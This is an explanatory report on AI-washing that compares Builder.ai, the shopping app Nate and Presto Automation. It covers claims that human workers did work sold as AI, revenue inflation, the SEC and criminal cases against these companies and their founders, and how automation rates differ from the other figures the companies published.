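# Builder.ai compared with other cases of humans hidden behind supposed AI

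## Builder.ai: former employees' accounts and the company's finances

AI-washing means overstating what a product's AI does or how much a business depends on AI. In one common form, a company sells a service as automated while hidden workers do some or most of the work. The best-known supposed example is Builder.ai, a London company that made apps for other businesses and became insolvent in May 2025. News outlets in several countries reported that its "AI" had been 700 engineers in India. That account is mostly wrong, although the company had overstated its AI in earlier years. Builder.ai failed for a different reason. Similar accusations have been made against the shopping app Nate, the drive-through ordering company Presto Automation, Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout and the receipt scanning of Expensify, which sells expense-report software.

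People do several different jobs behind AI products, and most of those jobs involve no deception. Some workers label recordings or receipts that the software has already handled, so that a model can learn from them. Others check cases where the software's confidence is low and correct its output before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. Others openly do the whole task, as the staff of any agency would. It is deceptive when people do the task and the company presents it as the machine's work. An outsider who sees only the advertising and the payroll will have trouble telling these arrangements apart. The most useful number for distinguishing them is the automation rate, the share of tasks completed with no human involvement, whether by customers, staff or remote workers. Builder.ai published many percentages over the years, but none of them was an automation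 rate.

### What the company sold

Builder.ai, Sachin Dev Duggal's company, started in 2016 and first traded as Engineer.ai. It offered custom apps to people who could not write software. Customers went through a menu on the website, pointed to existing apps that resembled their idea (Uber's, for instance) and chose features. The company quoted a price and a schedule, put together the common parts from code it already had, and gave the rest to developers. Duggal compared the experience to ordering a pizza. The company raised more than $500 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, according to *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025).

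Builder.ai used the brand name Natasha for most of its AI, but the name covered different things in different years, so it is hard to tell exactly what the company was claiming. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reconstructed much of the history from interviews with former staff. Orosz (2025) explains in *The Pulse #137* that Natasha was the label for every AI project in the company, including a chatbot, a database linking features to the blocks of code behind them, and models that predicted how long a job would take. In 2021 the company introduced Natasha to customers as a "personal app builder" who worked with a "network of geeks".

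Builder.ai openly acknowledged its human developers in an undated brochure, *Putting the AI into Builder.ai*, which described an "assembly line" that combined them with AI. According to the brochure, Natasha, the company's AI, suggested features and gathered 80% of the project information automatically, and software turned a designer's screens into code in 60 seconds. A developer selected by Natasha then customised the code, after facial recognition had confirmed the developer's identity. Software tested the app, and then people tested it again. The brochure said that 60% of the code was "pre-populated". A later page, *Natasha Everywhere*, written in the first person as Natasha, said "as much as 60%".

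This figure is a share of code, not an automation rate. If a developer has to finish every app, the automation rate for apps is zero, however much of each app's code is reused. Duggal explained the figure in a 2019 statement that appears in Analytics India Magazine's *Should Engineer.Ai Be Blamed For Exaggerated Claims?* He said that duplicated code makes up about 60% of an ordinary software product and that his machines produced this part. Programmers were reusing code, such as log-in screens, long before the practice was called AI, though it does save work.

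Builder.ai made a larger claim for its code generator, Natasha CodeGen, which it announced in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, and demonstrated in a series of videos in April 2024. According to Orosz, it worked much like other coding agents of the time. A user refined an idea with the help of mock-up screens, and the system broke it into tasks, each with conditions that the finished code had to meet. A large language model planned the steps for each task. The system wrote tests before it wrote the code, and submitted the code for review only if it passed every test. It generated the code with either OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. The team ran its own benchmarks on each new model and used whichever did best.

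The company's publicity made this sound more finished, and more of it developed in-house, than it was. On a page called *Turning your voice into code*, Builder.ai advertised a "patent pending method" and described a small language model, a reasoning engine and its own "Knowledge Graph". In an April 2024 press release, *Builder.ai Automates Path from User Story Direct to Working Code* (2024), it offered to take customers from a conversation "directly to working code". Later in the release, it stated only an aim that machines would complete over 90% of the code by the full rollout, counting reused features, which would be "a considerable transformation from our beta phase". The company expected developers to "concentrate on higher-level tasks" and did not claim anywhere in the release that they had gone.

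### The 700 engineers

The story that made Builder.ai famous appeared only after the company collapsed. Bernhard Engelbrecht, the founder of Ebern Finance, wrote on X that customers' requests went to an Indian office "where 700 Indians wrote code instead of AI". Business Today's *'700 Indian engineers posed as AI'* (2025) quoted him on 31 May. The Financial Times later traced the claim to an X post, apparently Engelbrecht's, by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. Linas Beliūnas, who writes a finance newsletter, repeated the claim to his more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers, and many publications picked it up from his post.

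It changed on the way. Engelbrecht's engineers wrote code, which real engineers at Builder.ai certainly did. By the time of International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees Pretending*, which credited the Times of India, they were impersonating a chatbot, a much stranger accusation. A moderator of the technology forum Hacker News went looking for evidence in early June and gave the result in the thread *Builder.ai Collapses*: the articles seemed to rest on the LinkedIn post and nothing else. The moderator's verdict was that "the substantiated claim is boring and the lurid claim is unsubstantiated". (The boring claim was accounting fraud.)

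Orosz had repeated the story too. A week later, on 12 June 2025, he retracted it, having spoken to several engineers who had worked at the company. They described three groups of people:

| Group | Size | Work |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen team | about 15, mostly in the UK, around 3 in India | the code generator |
| Internal engineers | about 300 | mainly in-house tools, among them versions of Slack, Zoom and Jira |
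| Outsourced developers | 500 to 1,000, in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere | customers' apps |

The AI team had about 30 people at its largest. Orosz thinks the number 700 probably came from the outsourced developers, who worked for contractors such as Globant and TatvaSoft. In 2024 the company had more than 500 client apps under way, so there were at most about two of these developers for each app.

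The accounts from Orosz's sources are good evidence that a working code generator existed. The sources are mostly anonymous, and they had a reason to defend the product because they feared that the viral story would damage their careers. Orosz sympathised, and ended by recommending them to employers. But their accounts are specific, down to the programming languages, and fit log output that the company had shown in its 2024 demonstration. Some of what they said is also unflattering. One blamed the company's failure on a lack of focus, and others described a quarrel over whether the main product was Natasha or the bespoke development service. The engineers were less well placed to know what salespeople promised customers. Orosz also doesn't give the share of client code that CodeGen wrote, the figure needed to settle how much the AI mattered to the business.

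He also argues that faking AI with people would have made no sense by 2024, and he gets there by trying to design the fraud. Suppose 700 developers each answer one customer's prompt by hand. A reply takes 10 to 30 minutes, and no customer will believe that a machine is at work. Streaming each keystroke to the screen helps a little. Paying a bonus for answers within three minutes helps more, but developers who are free to use any tool will then paste the prompt into a language model, because nothing else is fast enough. At that point the 700 people are an expensive way of passing messages to an AI, and a competent fraudster would connect the customer to the model directly. Builder.ai, Orosz concludes, had done just that, and had built no "Mechanical Turk". (The original Turk was an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a person inside; Amazon later borrowed the name for its marketplace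 in small paid tasks.)

This is a convincing argument against the chatbot version of the story. But it depends entirely on speed, and most of Builder.ai's customers were not paying for speed. They waited weeks for an app, long enough for a programmer in Hanoi or Kraków to do the work without anyone noticing a delay. The argument therefore cannot exclude the possibility that the company won orders on the strength of its AI and contractors then wrote most of what it delivered. Orosz's own headcount supports this possibility. Even that would not be a hoax, because the company disclosed the developers to customers who read its page on how an app gets made.

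The argument also depends on the date, because nobody could have connected the customer to a language model that could program before such models existed. If a company claimed then that AI was building its apps, people must have been building them.

### The 2019 report on Engineer.ai

That accusation had come up six years earlier. In August 2019, *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, by Newley Purnell and Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal, reported that current and former employees of Engineer.ai accused the company of exaggerating its AI to attract customers and investors. Documents and witnesses suggested that the company "doesn't use AI to assemble code for apps as it claims", according to the passage Slashdot reprinted, and that engineers in India and elsewhere did most of that work. People familiar with the company told the Journal that it had begun building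 its AI only about two months before and was at least a year from using any in its core service, according to TNW's *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps is just a bunch of human devs* (2019).

Duggal had given a different account at an event in New Delhi in 2018, where he introduced an AI called Natasha, three years before the launch that Orosz takes as its first appearance. "Majority of the work is done by AI," he told the audience, and said more than 26,000 engineers around the world added the small missing pieces. He claimed that AI had done 82% of the work on the event's app in under an hour and that engineers had then needed five weeks for the remaining 18%, so even by his own figures, nearly all the working time was human.

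Robert Holdheim, the company's former chief business officer, sued it in Los Angeles in February 2019, alleging that it had fired him after he confronted Duggal about the misuse of funds. According to Holdheim, Duggal was telling investors that the product was 80% finished when he had barely begun it, and defended himself by saying that every startup "exaggerates to get funding". Holdheim stood to gain from these claims, and they are credible mainly because the Journal's other sources and documents support his account of the state of the technology.

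Duggal denied misleading anyone. "We never said we use AI to assemble code," he told the Indian startup news site Entrackr. He said the company used a "human-assisted" process that combined AI, ordinary automation and people. He also denied the 80% claim. The company told Analytics India Magazine that its AI was a set of small neural networks that supplied inputs to a pricing formula, and that fully automatic software development was at least seven years away. Jungle Ventures and the SoftBank subsidiary Deepcore, which both had money invested in the company, supported it, and Jungle said Duggal had always been honest about the human part.

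The denial settles most of the factual dispute, because if AI did not assemble the code, the Journal's central finding was right. That leaves only the question of what Duggal had led people to believe. His later version is difficult to reconcile with the New Delhi speech or with the company's staffing. The company told Entrackr that it had about 78 engineers, 7% of them on "Intelligent Systems", which comes to five or six people. AI-washing seems a fair description for 2018 and 2019. Hidden labour is harder to establish even for those years, because Duggal mentioned his engineers alongside the AI and openly said that they shared the work, though he exaggerated the AI's share.

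### How the money ran out

Builder.ai survived the 2019 report and raised $250 million in a single round in May 2023. Its overstated revenue later led to its collapse. When the company sought an emergency loan in 2024, it told lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit to expect sales of $220 million for the year. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the true figure was about $50 million (*Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors*, 2025). The Financial Times, whose reporting Orosz quotes, had similar numbers from provisional accounts that the company gave its auditor. These showed sales of about $55 million for 2024 and about $45 million for 2023. The company had previously reported $180 million for 2023. In both years, real sales were roughly a quarter of what the company had told investors and lenders.

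Duggal lost his job as chief executive early in 2025, as investors began to suspect him of inflating figures, according to Bloomberg's *'Entrepreneur of the Year' Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025). Manpreet Ratia succeeded him in March. The new management found recorded sales that customers had left unpaid for long periods, and hired a law firm to investigate; the lawyers reportedly saw signs of an effort to inflate revenue. Viola, a lender, then took $37 million out of the company's accounts, Business Today reported, and regulatory restrictions tied up the money left in India, so Builder.ai could no longer pay its staff. In a note to investors, Ratia blamed the creditors and insisted that the turnaround had been on track.

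Round-tripping, in which two companies bill each other for similar amounts to inflate their sales, may account for some of the missing revenue. If each invoices the other for $10 million, both can record $10 million in sales, though neither is any richer. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) reports, based on documents, that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media company, regularly billed each other for roughly the same amounts between 2021 and 2024. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Builder.ai did this to make its sales look larger. VerSe's co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegations "absolutely baseless and false" and said that VerSe had not billed for services it did not provide. Two companies can buy real services from each other, so matching invoices alone do not prove a sham. The accusation depends on what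 Bloomberg's sources said about the purpose of the billing.

Former employees also give more ordinary reasons for the weak sales. Orosz points to the hundreds of engineers who rebuilt office software that the company could have bought. Yash Mittal, a former associate product director, wrote that fraud among the outside developers led to a "cat and mouse" game lasting nearly two years. The company's monitoring system caught contractors billing for eight hours when they had worked fewer. These problems would not have affected a business in which AI did most of the building. Investors who believed Builder.ai was such a business would have expected sales to grow quickly without a matching growth in labour, and the inflated accounts reported the sales they expected.

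### The legal position

In the weeks before the insolvency, federal prosecutors in Manhattan demanded customer lists and accounting policies from Builder.ai, and its lawyer told employees to preserve documents, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Nicol-Schwarz. Some workers later said they had received subpoenas, according to The National's *Former Builder.ai CEO Sachin Dev Duggal withdrawn from tech conference amid controversy* of July 2025. The records prosecutors demanded and the reported suspicions both concern sales. Duggal denies knowingly defrauding investors, the trade site DigiconAsia reported. No US charges over Builder.ai appear to have been filed by early December 2026.

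Builder.ai's founder, Duggal, faces a criminal case in India that has no bearing on whether the company's AI assistant, Natasha, worked. *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (Crosby, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Directorate of Enforcement, the Indian agency that investigates money laundering, filed a criminal complaint naming him as "the key beneficiary" of money siphoned from Videocon, a defunct electronics manufacturer. The complaint centres on Nivio, a cloud computing company that Duggal ran before Builder.ai. According to the news site NeuronFeed, one alleged transaction was a payment of 3.7 million Swiss francs from a Videocon company abroad to Duggal's Swiss holding company in May 2011, a day after the two sides signed a contract. The agency regards the valuation behind the payment as heavily inflated.

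Duggal had denied involvement when the investigation became public two years earlier. The company said in a statement on 10 April 2024, *Builder.ai-Clarification-10.04.2024*, that he had no part in the transactions under investigation, that the agency had sought him only as a witness, and that he was challenging the resulting warrants in the Delhi High Court.

On 17 April 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of Harish Chidambaran and Farhan Naqvi, the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold AI for workplace training. The fraud they allege looks much like the one alleged at Builder.ai. According to *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, the allegations include sham customers, money sent out to them and back again, and the fabrication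 of at least 90% of the $421 million reported for 2023. Prosecutors emphasized investors' excitement about AI in their press release, but Debevoise observes that the charges are for conventional accounting and securities fraud and do not depend on what the company's software could do.

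## Nate: what the criminal charges allege

The criminal case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, does depend on what his software could do. On 9 April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with defrauding investors by passing off manual work as AI. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, sued him the same day. Saniger has pleaded not guilty and no court has tested the evidence, so the account below, drawn from these two filings, is what the government alleges.

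### A single tap

Nate, which Saniger founded in New York in 2018, offered to let people buy from any online shop with one tap. A user who found sneakers on a retailer's site could open the app and press "buy", and Nate's AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details, and confirm the purchase. Nate charged $1 per transaction and saved shoppers a minute or two of typing, according to a 2022 article by Malique Morris in the technology publication The Information.

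Such a service appealed to investors because it could grow cheaply. Saniger told them that Nate could buy an item in under three seconds and handle 10,000 transactions a day, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. If people typed in that many orders at two minutes each, the work would take about 330 hours a day, or roughly forty full-time workers, and doubling the orders would double the workers needed. Software could process another 10,000 orders at little extra cost. Combs (2025) reports in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* that Nate itself told investors the lack of human involvement would let the business scale.

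### What Saniger allegedly told investors

Saniger began seeking his first outside investment in the spring of 2019, more than a year before he launched the app to the public. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) quotes a pitch document from this period, which he approved, describing Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention". He told one venture capital fund that neural networks processed the purchases and that an order took 10 seconds on average. The SEC alleges that Nate had no working AI model and that the app sent its orders to contractors, mostly in the Philippines, who filled in the checkout pages. That fund and another each invested $4 million in the spring of 2020.

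An employee of one of the two funds asked how often the system currently failed and a human had to get involved. Saniger replied on 28 February 2020 that, counting "the automation piece only" and assuming a user base representative of the whole world, success ranged from 93% to 97%, and that it was above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand that month.

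Saniger excluded failures such as declined cards and assumed a mix of users that Nate did not have, so a defence lawyer could argue that his percentages estimated how the system would perform under other conditions. But the investor had asked about the present, and an honest estimate would have needed some working automation to measure, which Nate lacked, according to the SEC.

Nate raised about $34 million more in a second round between February and June 2021. Investors received a presentation stating that its neural networks "understand HTML and transact on websites in the same way consumers do". On 11 June an employee who worked on automation told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

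This message is the strongest evidence in the SEC's complaint because the employee wrote it to Saniger at the time, about the very thing the investor had asked about. Its figure is also an automation rate, unlike any of the percentages Builder.ai published. But the funding round closed in the same month, and the SEC does not give the day, so the message alone cannot establish what Saniger knew while he was still pitching. To show that, the SEC relies on regular updates from his engineering leads, who allegedly told him at various times that they had yet to develop working AI.

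According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Saniger repeatedly told prospective investors that the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases", an engineering term for unusual situations that a system handles badly. Most automated services have some, and sending them to a person is an ordinary use of a human in the loop. Whether his description was honest depends on how many orders needed a person. It would be fair if people stepped in for 3% of orders, but not if they completed nearly all of them.

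### The purchasing assistants

Prosecutors say that Saniger used hundreds of contractors, called "purchasing assistants", at a call centre in the Philippines. He allegedly hid the extent of their work from most of Nate's staff by restricting access to a dashboard that displayed the automation rate and telling employees not to disclose the rate because it was a "trade secret". Ordinary confidentiality does not easily explain why a founder would hide the rate from his own employees while quoting a success rate of 93% to 97% to an outside investor.

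He also told the contractors to remove any mention of Nate from their social media, according to *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, by the law firm White & Case. Builder.ai, by comparison, described its human developers in a brochure.

The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations for investors to make sure that test purchases went through. It says he also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. It also alleges that an employee of one of the funds made a test purchase before the fund invested, and that the purchase's apparent success led the employee to believe the app worked as Saniger had described.

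A test purchase is a poor check on this product because the buyer sees only whether the order goes through. Gergely Orosz argued that nobody could have faked Builder.ai's code generator with people, since a customer waiting for a reply would notice the delay. Nate's shoppers, however, had no reason to keep watching after they pressed "buy." The Information reported that Nate sometimes placed orders hours later, and the VIP list would have kept investors from experiencing such delays.

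In October 2021, a tropical storm in the Philippines created a backlog of purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted in PhilSTAR Life's *Tech CEO charged with fraud* (2025). If the allegation is true, it suggests that people were processing the orders, because software would not have needed a second call centre. Saniger also had staff put investors' orders first, CBS News reported, so investors probably never noticed the slowdown. Combs writes that the disaster caused the deception to unravel, but according to the SEC, Nate continued raising money until a news report in June 2022.

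### Bots and the promised AI

Nate did eventually automate some of its orders. In the autumn of 2021, as the holiday shopping season approached, Saniger allegedly directed his engineers to build bots, programs that carry out a fixed routine on a website. Orders also surged late that year. Nate was offering new customers $50 to spend at shops such as Best Buy and Walmart, and people discovered they could collect the money repeatedly by opening several accounts, The Information reported. Orders fell back when the promotion ended around Christmas.

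The SEC accepts that from that autumn the app completed "a significant portion" of transactions without manual processing. The government's near-zero automation rate therefore applies only to the earlier period, when Saniger raised both rounds of money.

Prosecutors nevertheless treat the bots as part of the deception, because Saniger had promised something different. The AI he described would have read an unfamiliar page, worked out what each field was for, and filled it in as a person does. According to the SEC, Nate's bots could complete purchases only on websites for which engineers had specifically trained them. An engineer who writes a bot for a particular shop in effect gives it a list of instructions, such as which button to click and which box to type the address in, and the bot stops working when the shop moves the box.

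Bots remove the labour cost of each additional order, but engineers have to prepare them for each additional shop and repair them when a site changes. This was a serious weakness for a business that promised to buy from any shop. The bots also gave Nate little that a competitor could not build. Prosecutors allege that Saniger knew Nate had no advanced AI to set it apart from other e-commerce companies.

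Saniger himself had distinguished Nate from bots. In his first pitch document he warned that bots "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site", changes its design or tests different versions of a page. He dismissed them as "dumb bots", and assured one investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). "AI" has no settled definition, so another founder might argue that a shopping bot is AI in a loose sense, but Saniger would have to explain why he had told investors the opposite.

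### A real attempt to build it

Nate did try to develop AI. The U.S. Attorney's Office acknowledges that Saniger obtained AI technology from an outside supplier and employed data scientists to build on it. But according to the indictment, as quoted by Combs, automating purchases with AI "was always the goal, it was never the reality". Prosecutors say that the technology never became able to complete purchases "consistently", which leaves open whether it sometimes did. The SEC goes further, saying that Nate had no working AI model during either round of fundraising.

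Sincerely trying to build the AI is no defence to these charges, because they concern what Saniger said the product could already do. If he had told investors that people were placing the orders for now and that he sincerely expected AI to take over within a year, they would have knowingly accepted the risk of losing money if the AI failed. Instead, he allegedly described the AI as finished, which would have hidden that risk and led investors to finance research when they thought they were paying for a working product. Builder.ai's April 2024 press release was more careful on this point, describing machine completion of over 90% of the code as an aim.

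It could still help Saniger if his hopes for the technology had led him to sincerely believe that it already worked. The SEC alleges that he made false statements "knowingly or recklessly", and a founder who honestly and reasonably believed his own claims would have done neither. The engineers' updates, the dashboard and the Slack message are so important to the case because they bear on what he knew. Part of the SEC's suit requires only negligence, a lower standard that the agency had also used in its settlement with Presto Automation three months earlier.

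### How Nate ended

The Information published the first public account of the manual work in an article that the SEC dates to June 2022. Two people with direct knowledge of Nate's practices told the publication that workers in the Philippines had entered customers' data by hand for "a significant portion" of transactions in 2021. Another source said that Nate had not disclosed this to at least some of the investors it approached. The claim about "a significant portion" is weaker than the government's, since it could mean well short of all transactions. But the article came almost three years before the charges, so it independently supports the central allegation.

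According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the indictment, Saniger responded by telling investors that Nate had used humans in the loop only for payments risk, data labelling, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts) and purchases in certain "edge cases". AI companies can legitimately use people for all of these jobs. Prosecutors allege that his explanation was false, because Nate had never deployed AI that could make the purchases. The "essentially zero" message was sent a year earlier, and bots were handling some orders by 2022. The SEC's complaint gives no automation rate for 2022, so it does not establish how many purchases still needed a person when Saniger gave this explanation.

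Nate could not complete its next funding round. The Information later reported that the company had stopped processing payments and dismissed most of its workforce. In January 2023 Saniger closed Nate through an assignment for the benefit of creditors, a procedure similar to bankruptcy but governed by state law. Shareholders got nothing back and lost tens of millions of dollars. The SEC says Nate raised over $42 million, and prosecutors say more than $40 million. The Information had reported more than $50 million over two years, from backers including Coatue Management and Forerunner Ventures. Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor in June 2021, the month of the Slack message.

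The exposure may not have been the only cause of Nate's failure. Transaction volumes never took off, according to The Information, and working AI would not have fixed a shortage of customers.

### The case so far

Prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and want him to forfeit the proceeds. The SEC is asking the court for civil penalties, repayment of his gains and a lifetime ban on serving as a company officer or director, as Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) explain in *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing*. Both cases were dormant when they wrote in July 2025, because Saniger lived in Spain and the SEC had not managed to serve him with its complaint.

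He later waived extradition, and in December 2025 he pleaded not guilty. The court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain with limits on his travel, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026 Quinn Emanuel reported that pretrial motions were due in September and the judge had set a status conference for 5 November. By then the SEC had served him in Spain, and the first conference in its case was scheduled for 26 June. No trial date, ruling or change of plea appears to have become public by early December 2026.

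Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case over a company's claims about its AI to head for trial rather than settle. In earlier cases, two investment advisers paid penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

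## Presto Automation: what the regulator found

On 14 January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through orders at fast-food restaurants. Presto settled the case without a trial by consenting to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

Presto, a California company founded in 2008, made nearly all its money from tablets that diners used to order and pay at chains such as Applebee's and Chili's. In 2021 it was preparing to go public by merging with Ventoux, a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), which is a listed shell company created to merge with a private business. Presto promoted its drive-through AI, Presto Voice, to investors and played down the tablets. The merger closed in September 2022, and Presto received about $49.8 million from an accompanying private share sale. A year later,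 in the annual report included in Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement No. 1* (2023), the company still described its revenue from Presto Voice as immaterial.

### The path of an order

Presto began installing its own version of Presto Voice in September 2022. A driver spoke into the restaurant's speaker, and software turned the speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. Software then turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the driver. According to the SEC, Presto designed the system to depend on these workers, and it could not process any order without them.

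Drivers were talking to a machine, but it could only transcribe and speak. Presto later disclosed that it had customised a "widely licensed third-party platform" for these functions.

Entering a burger order takes only seconds, unlike writing code, so Presto Automation's workers could do it while the driver waited. Presto listed this human involvement among its competitive strengths, telling investors that it was integrated so smoothly that guests were "unaware of the human oversight". In June 2023 the company had 137 full-time employees and 149 contractors, most of whom took orders remotely.

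That month it began testing a more advanced version at a few restaurants. This version could enter some orders itself, but workers still entered about 70% of orders until at least December 2023, so at most about 30% were automated. Presto said that people also supervised the orders the system entered and were ready to correct them, but it did not disclose how often they had to.

Most restaurants with Presto Voice used neither version. Presto had 373 locations at the end of September 2023, and the large majority belonged to the burger chain Checkers, which used technology from another company, Hi Auto. The finding that people entered every order therefore covers only a minority of Presto's locations. The SEC says Presto's executives understood that human agents supported Hi Auto's system "to some extent", but it makes no finding about how many orders those agents handled.

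### Three misleading claims

Presto's first misleading claim was that Hi Auto's technology was its own. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on Hi Auto's system, but Presto described it to investors as "our technology" and "Presto's speech recognition technology". A January 2022 press release mentioned Hi Auto once, as a partner in developing the product. According to the SEC, Presto began developing its own technology in early 2022, but Presto's annual report gives the date as 2020.

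Software companies often build on a supplier's technology, as Builder.ai did with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Presto's reliance on Hi Auto mattered to investors because Hi Auto could end the arrangement and took between 64% and 68% of what Checkers restaurants paid for Presto Voice. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank had to ask Presto whether it could keep serving its largest voice customer if Hi Auto left.

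Presto also claimed, in five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". At the restaurants using its own system, Presto had only moved that job to workers in another country. For the restaurants using Hi Auto's system, the SEC objects that Presto did not know enough about how the system worked to make the claim.

In its third claim, Presto told investors that Presto Voice had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at Checkers and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It used the two terms interchangeably and counted an intervention only when restaurant staff had to step in. While Presto relied entirely on Hi Auto, it got the figures from Hi Auto and had not verified them.

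Suppose the first version of Presto's own system takes 100 orders at a non-intervention rate of 85%, the average that the company later disclosed. Restaurant staff step in on 15 orders, and remote workers enter all 100. Presto reports a non-intervention rate of 85%, but the automation rate is 0%. If Presto then replaces every remote worker with flawless software and the staff still step in on 15 orders, the automation rate rises to 85% while the non-intervention rate stays the same. An investor who saw only the non-intervention rate could not tell the two systems apart.

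The non-intervention rate is still useful to a restaurant owner, who wants to know how often the crew must pick up the headset. Investors needed the automation rate because Presto was paying the remote workers. According to Presto Automation's *Prospectus Supplement* (2023), the company expected in November 2023 to make a profit at restaurant level once half of its orders no longer needed an agent.

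People outside the company believed the figures. When the Mexican-style chain Del Taco signed up, the trade publication Restaurant Business reported that the bot completed over 95% of orders "without human intervention". (Del Taco later decided not to go ahead.) According to the SEC, an analyst who covered Presto's shares also mistakenly believed this, and would have considered the truth important in rating them.

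### What executives wrote to each other

Presto's executives knew about the workers from the start. In January 2022, eight months before the company installed its own system, one executive told another that accuracy was "not a major concern" with humans in the loop and could reach "95% or more".

In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues against quoting customers an automation rate, because the term "infers no supervision which isn't true". The group then discussed alternative terms. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, since the software did transcribe and speak, but it did not enter the orders. Several other senior executives raised similar concerns.

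Presto nevertheless repeated its claim to eliminate human order taking as late as 1 May 2023, and it raised another $9.5 million from private investors three weeks later. The SEC chose these excerpts and has not published the full conversations. The October discussion might have been an honest attempt to find an accurate term, but if so, Presto did not act on the result until it was under investigation.

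### How the facts came out

Presto learned of the SEC's investigation in July 2023. In August it was still advertising that Presto Voice "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention", according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*. By December Presto had changed "human" to "restaurant staff".

The company disclosed the rest in stages. In its annual report of 11 October, it identified Hi Auto as the supplier at Checkers and said that off-site agents entered, checked and corrected orders, but not how many orders this involved. It also gave the 85% average in that report and explained that the figure refers to restaurant staff, although the SEC dates that disclosure to December.

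In mid-November, while offering new shares, Presto said that "over 70% of orders" required a human agent. The press reported this, and on 8 December The Star in Malaysia ran a Bloomberg story under the title *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023). The headline was more accurate than Presto's figure. On 14 December, Presto Automation explained in its *Form 8-K* (2023) that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version. At all the other restaurants using Presto's own technology, agents entered every order.

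Presto defended its use of human agents on the grounds that they kept orders accurate. It said that keeping humans in the loop was common in the industry, and that their work also produced training data, so the software would need fewer of them over time. It aimed to process 50% of orders without human agents by the end of June 2024 and 70% by the end of that year. Even so, Gizmodo reported that Presto's new chief executive had said on an earnings call that human agents would "always play a role in ensuring order accuracy".

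Accuracy is a good reason to employ the workers if the software is unreliable, but it does not explain why Presto told investors that it had eliminated human order taking. The defence also suits the newer version, in which workers check the software's attempts, better than the original, in which they entered every order themselves.

### The legal result

The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which forbids sellers of securities from obtaining money through untrue or misleading statements about important facts. The SEC had to show only negligence, meaning that Presto had failed to take reasonable care, whereas the criminal fraud charges against Saniger require proof of intent. Lazarus (2026), in *The next wave of AI drive-thrus is here*, refers to an "SEC fraud charge" against Presto, which suggests deliberate deception that the agency did not need to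 prove.

The SEC also found that Presto had no established process for reviewing its regular reports to investors, and that nobody there was formally responsible for their accuracy. This did not change until December 2024, a year after the corrections. The law blog Cooley PubCo (2025) points out that the SEC's order does not use the term "AI-washing". Lawyers still generally classify the case as AI-washing. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, calls it the SEC's first such action against a company formed through a SPAC merger.

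The SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but did not fine it. In its website summary, the SEC (2025) attributes the lack of a fine to the company's cooperation and its efforts to put things right. In the order, it says it also considered Presto's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the company's shares the previous August. The lack of a fine is therefore a poor guide to how serious the SEC thought the violations were.

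A settled order is weaker evidence than a court judgment. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, no judge or jury weighed them, and they do not bind anyone else, including the executives who wrote the messages. A company that is short of money may also settle a case it could have fought. But the findings about the technology do not depend on the settlement, because Presto itself had published the main facts more than a year earlier: the remote workers who entered the orders, Hi Auto's role at Checkers, and a rate that left out everyone outside the restaurant. The public's only evidence of what the executives knew is the SEC's selection of their messages.

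### Presto since the sale

By the time of the order, Presto Automation had sold Presto Voice. Investors led by the venture capital firm Remus Capital bought the business at an auction on 3 December 2024, as Presto (2025) announced on 7 January. They put it into a new private company, Presto Phoenix, with $18 million of new capital and the same technology and team. Krishna Gupta, who heads Remus and formerly chaired Presto Automation, is now chief executive of Presto Phoenix.

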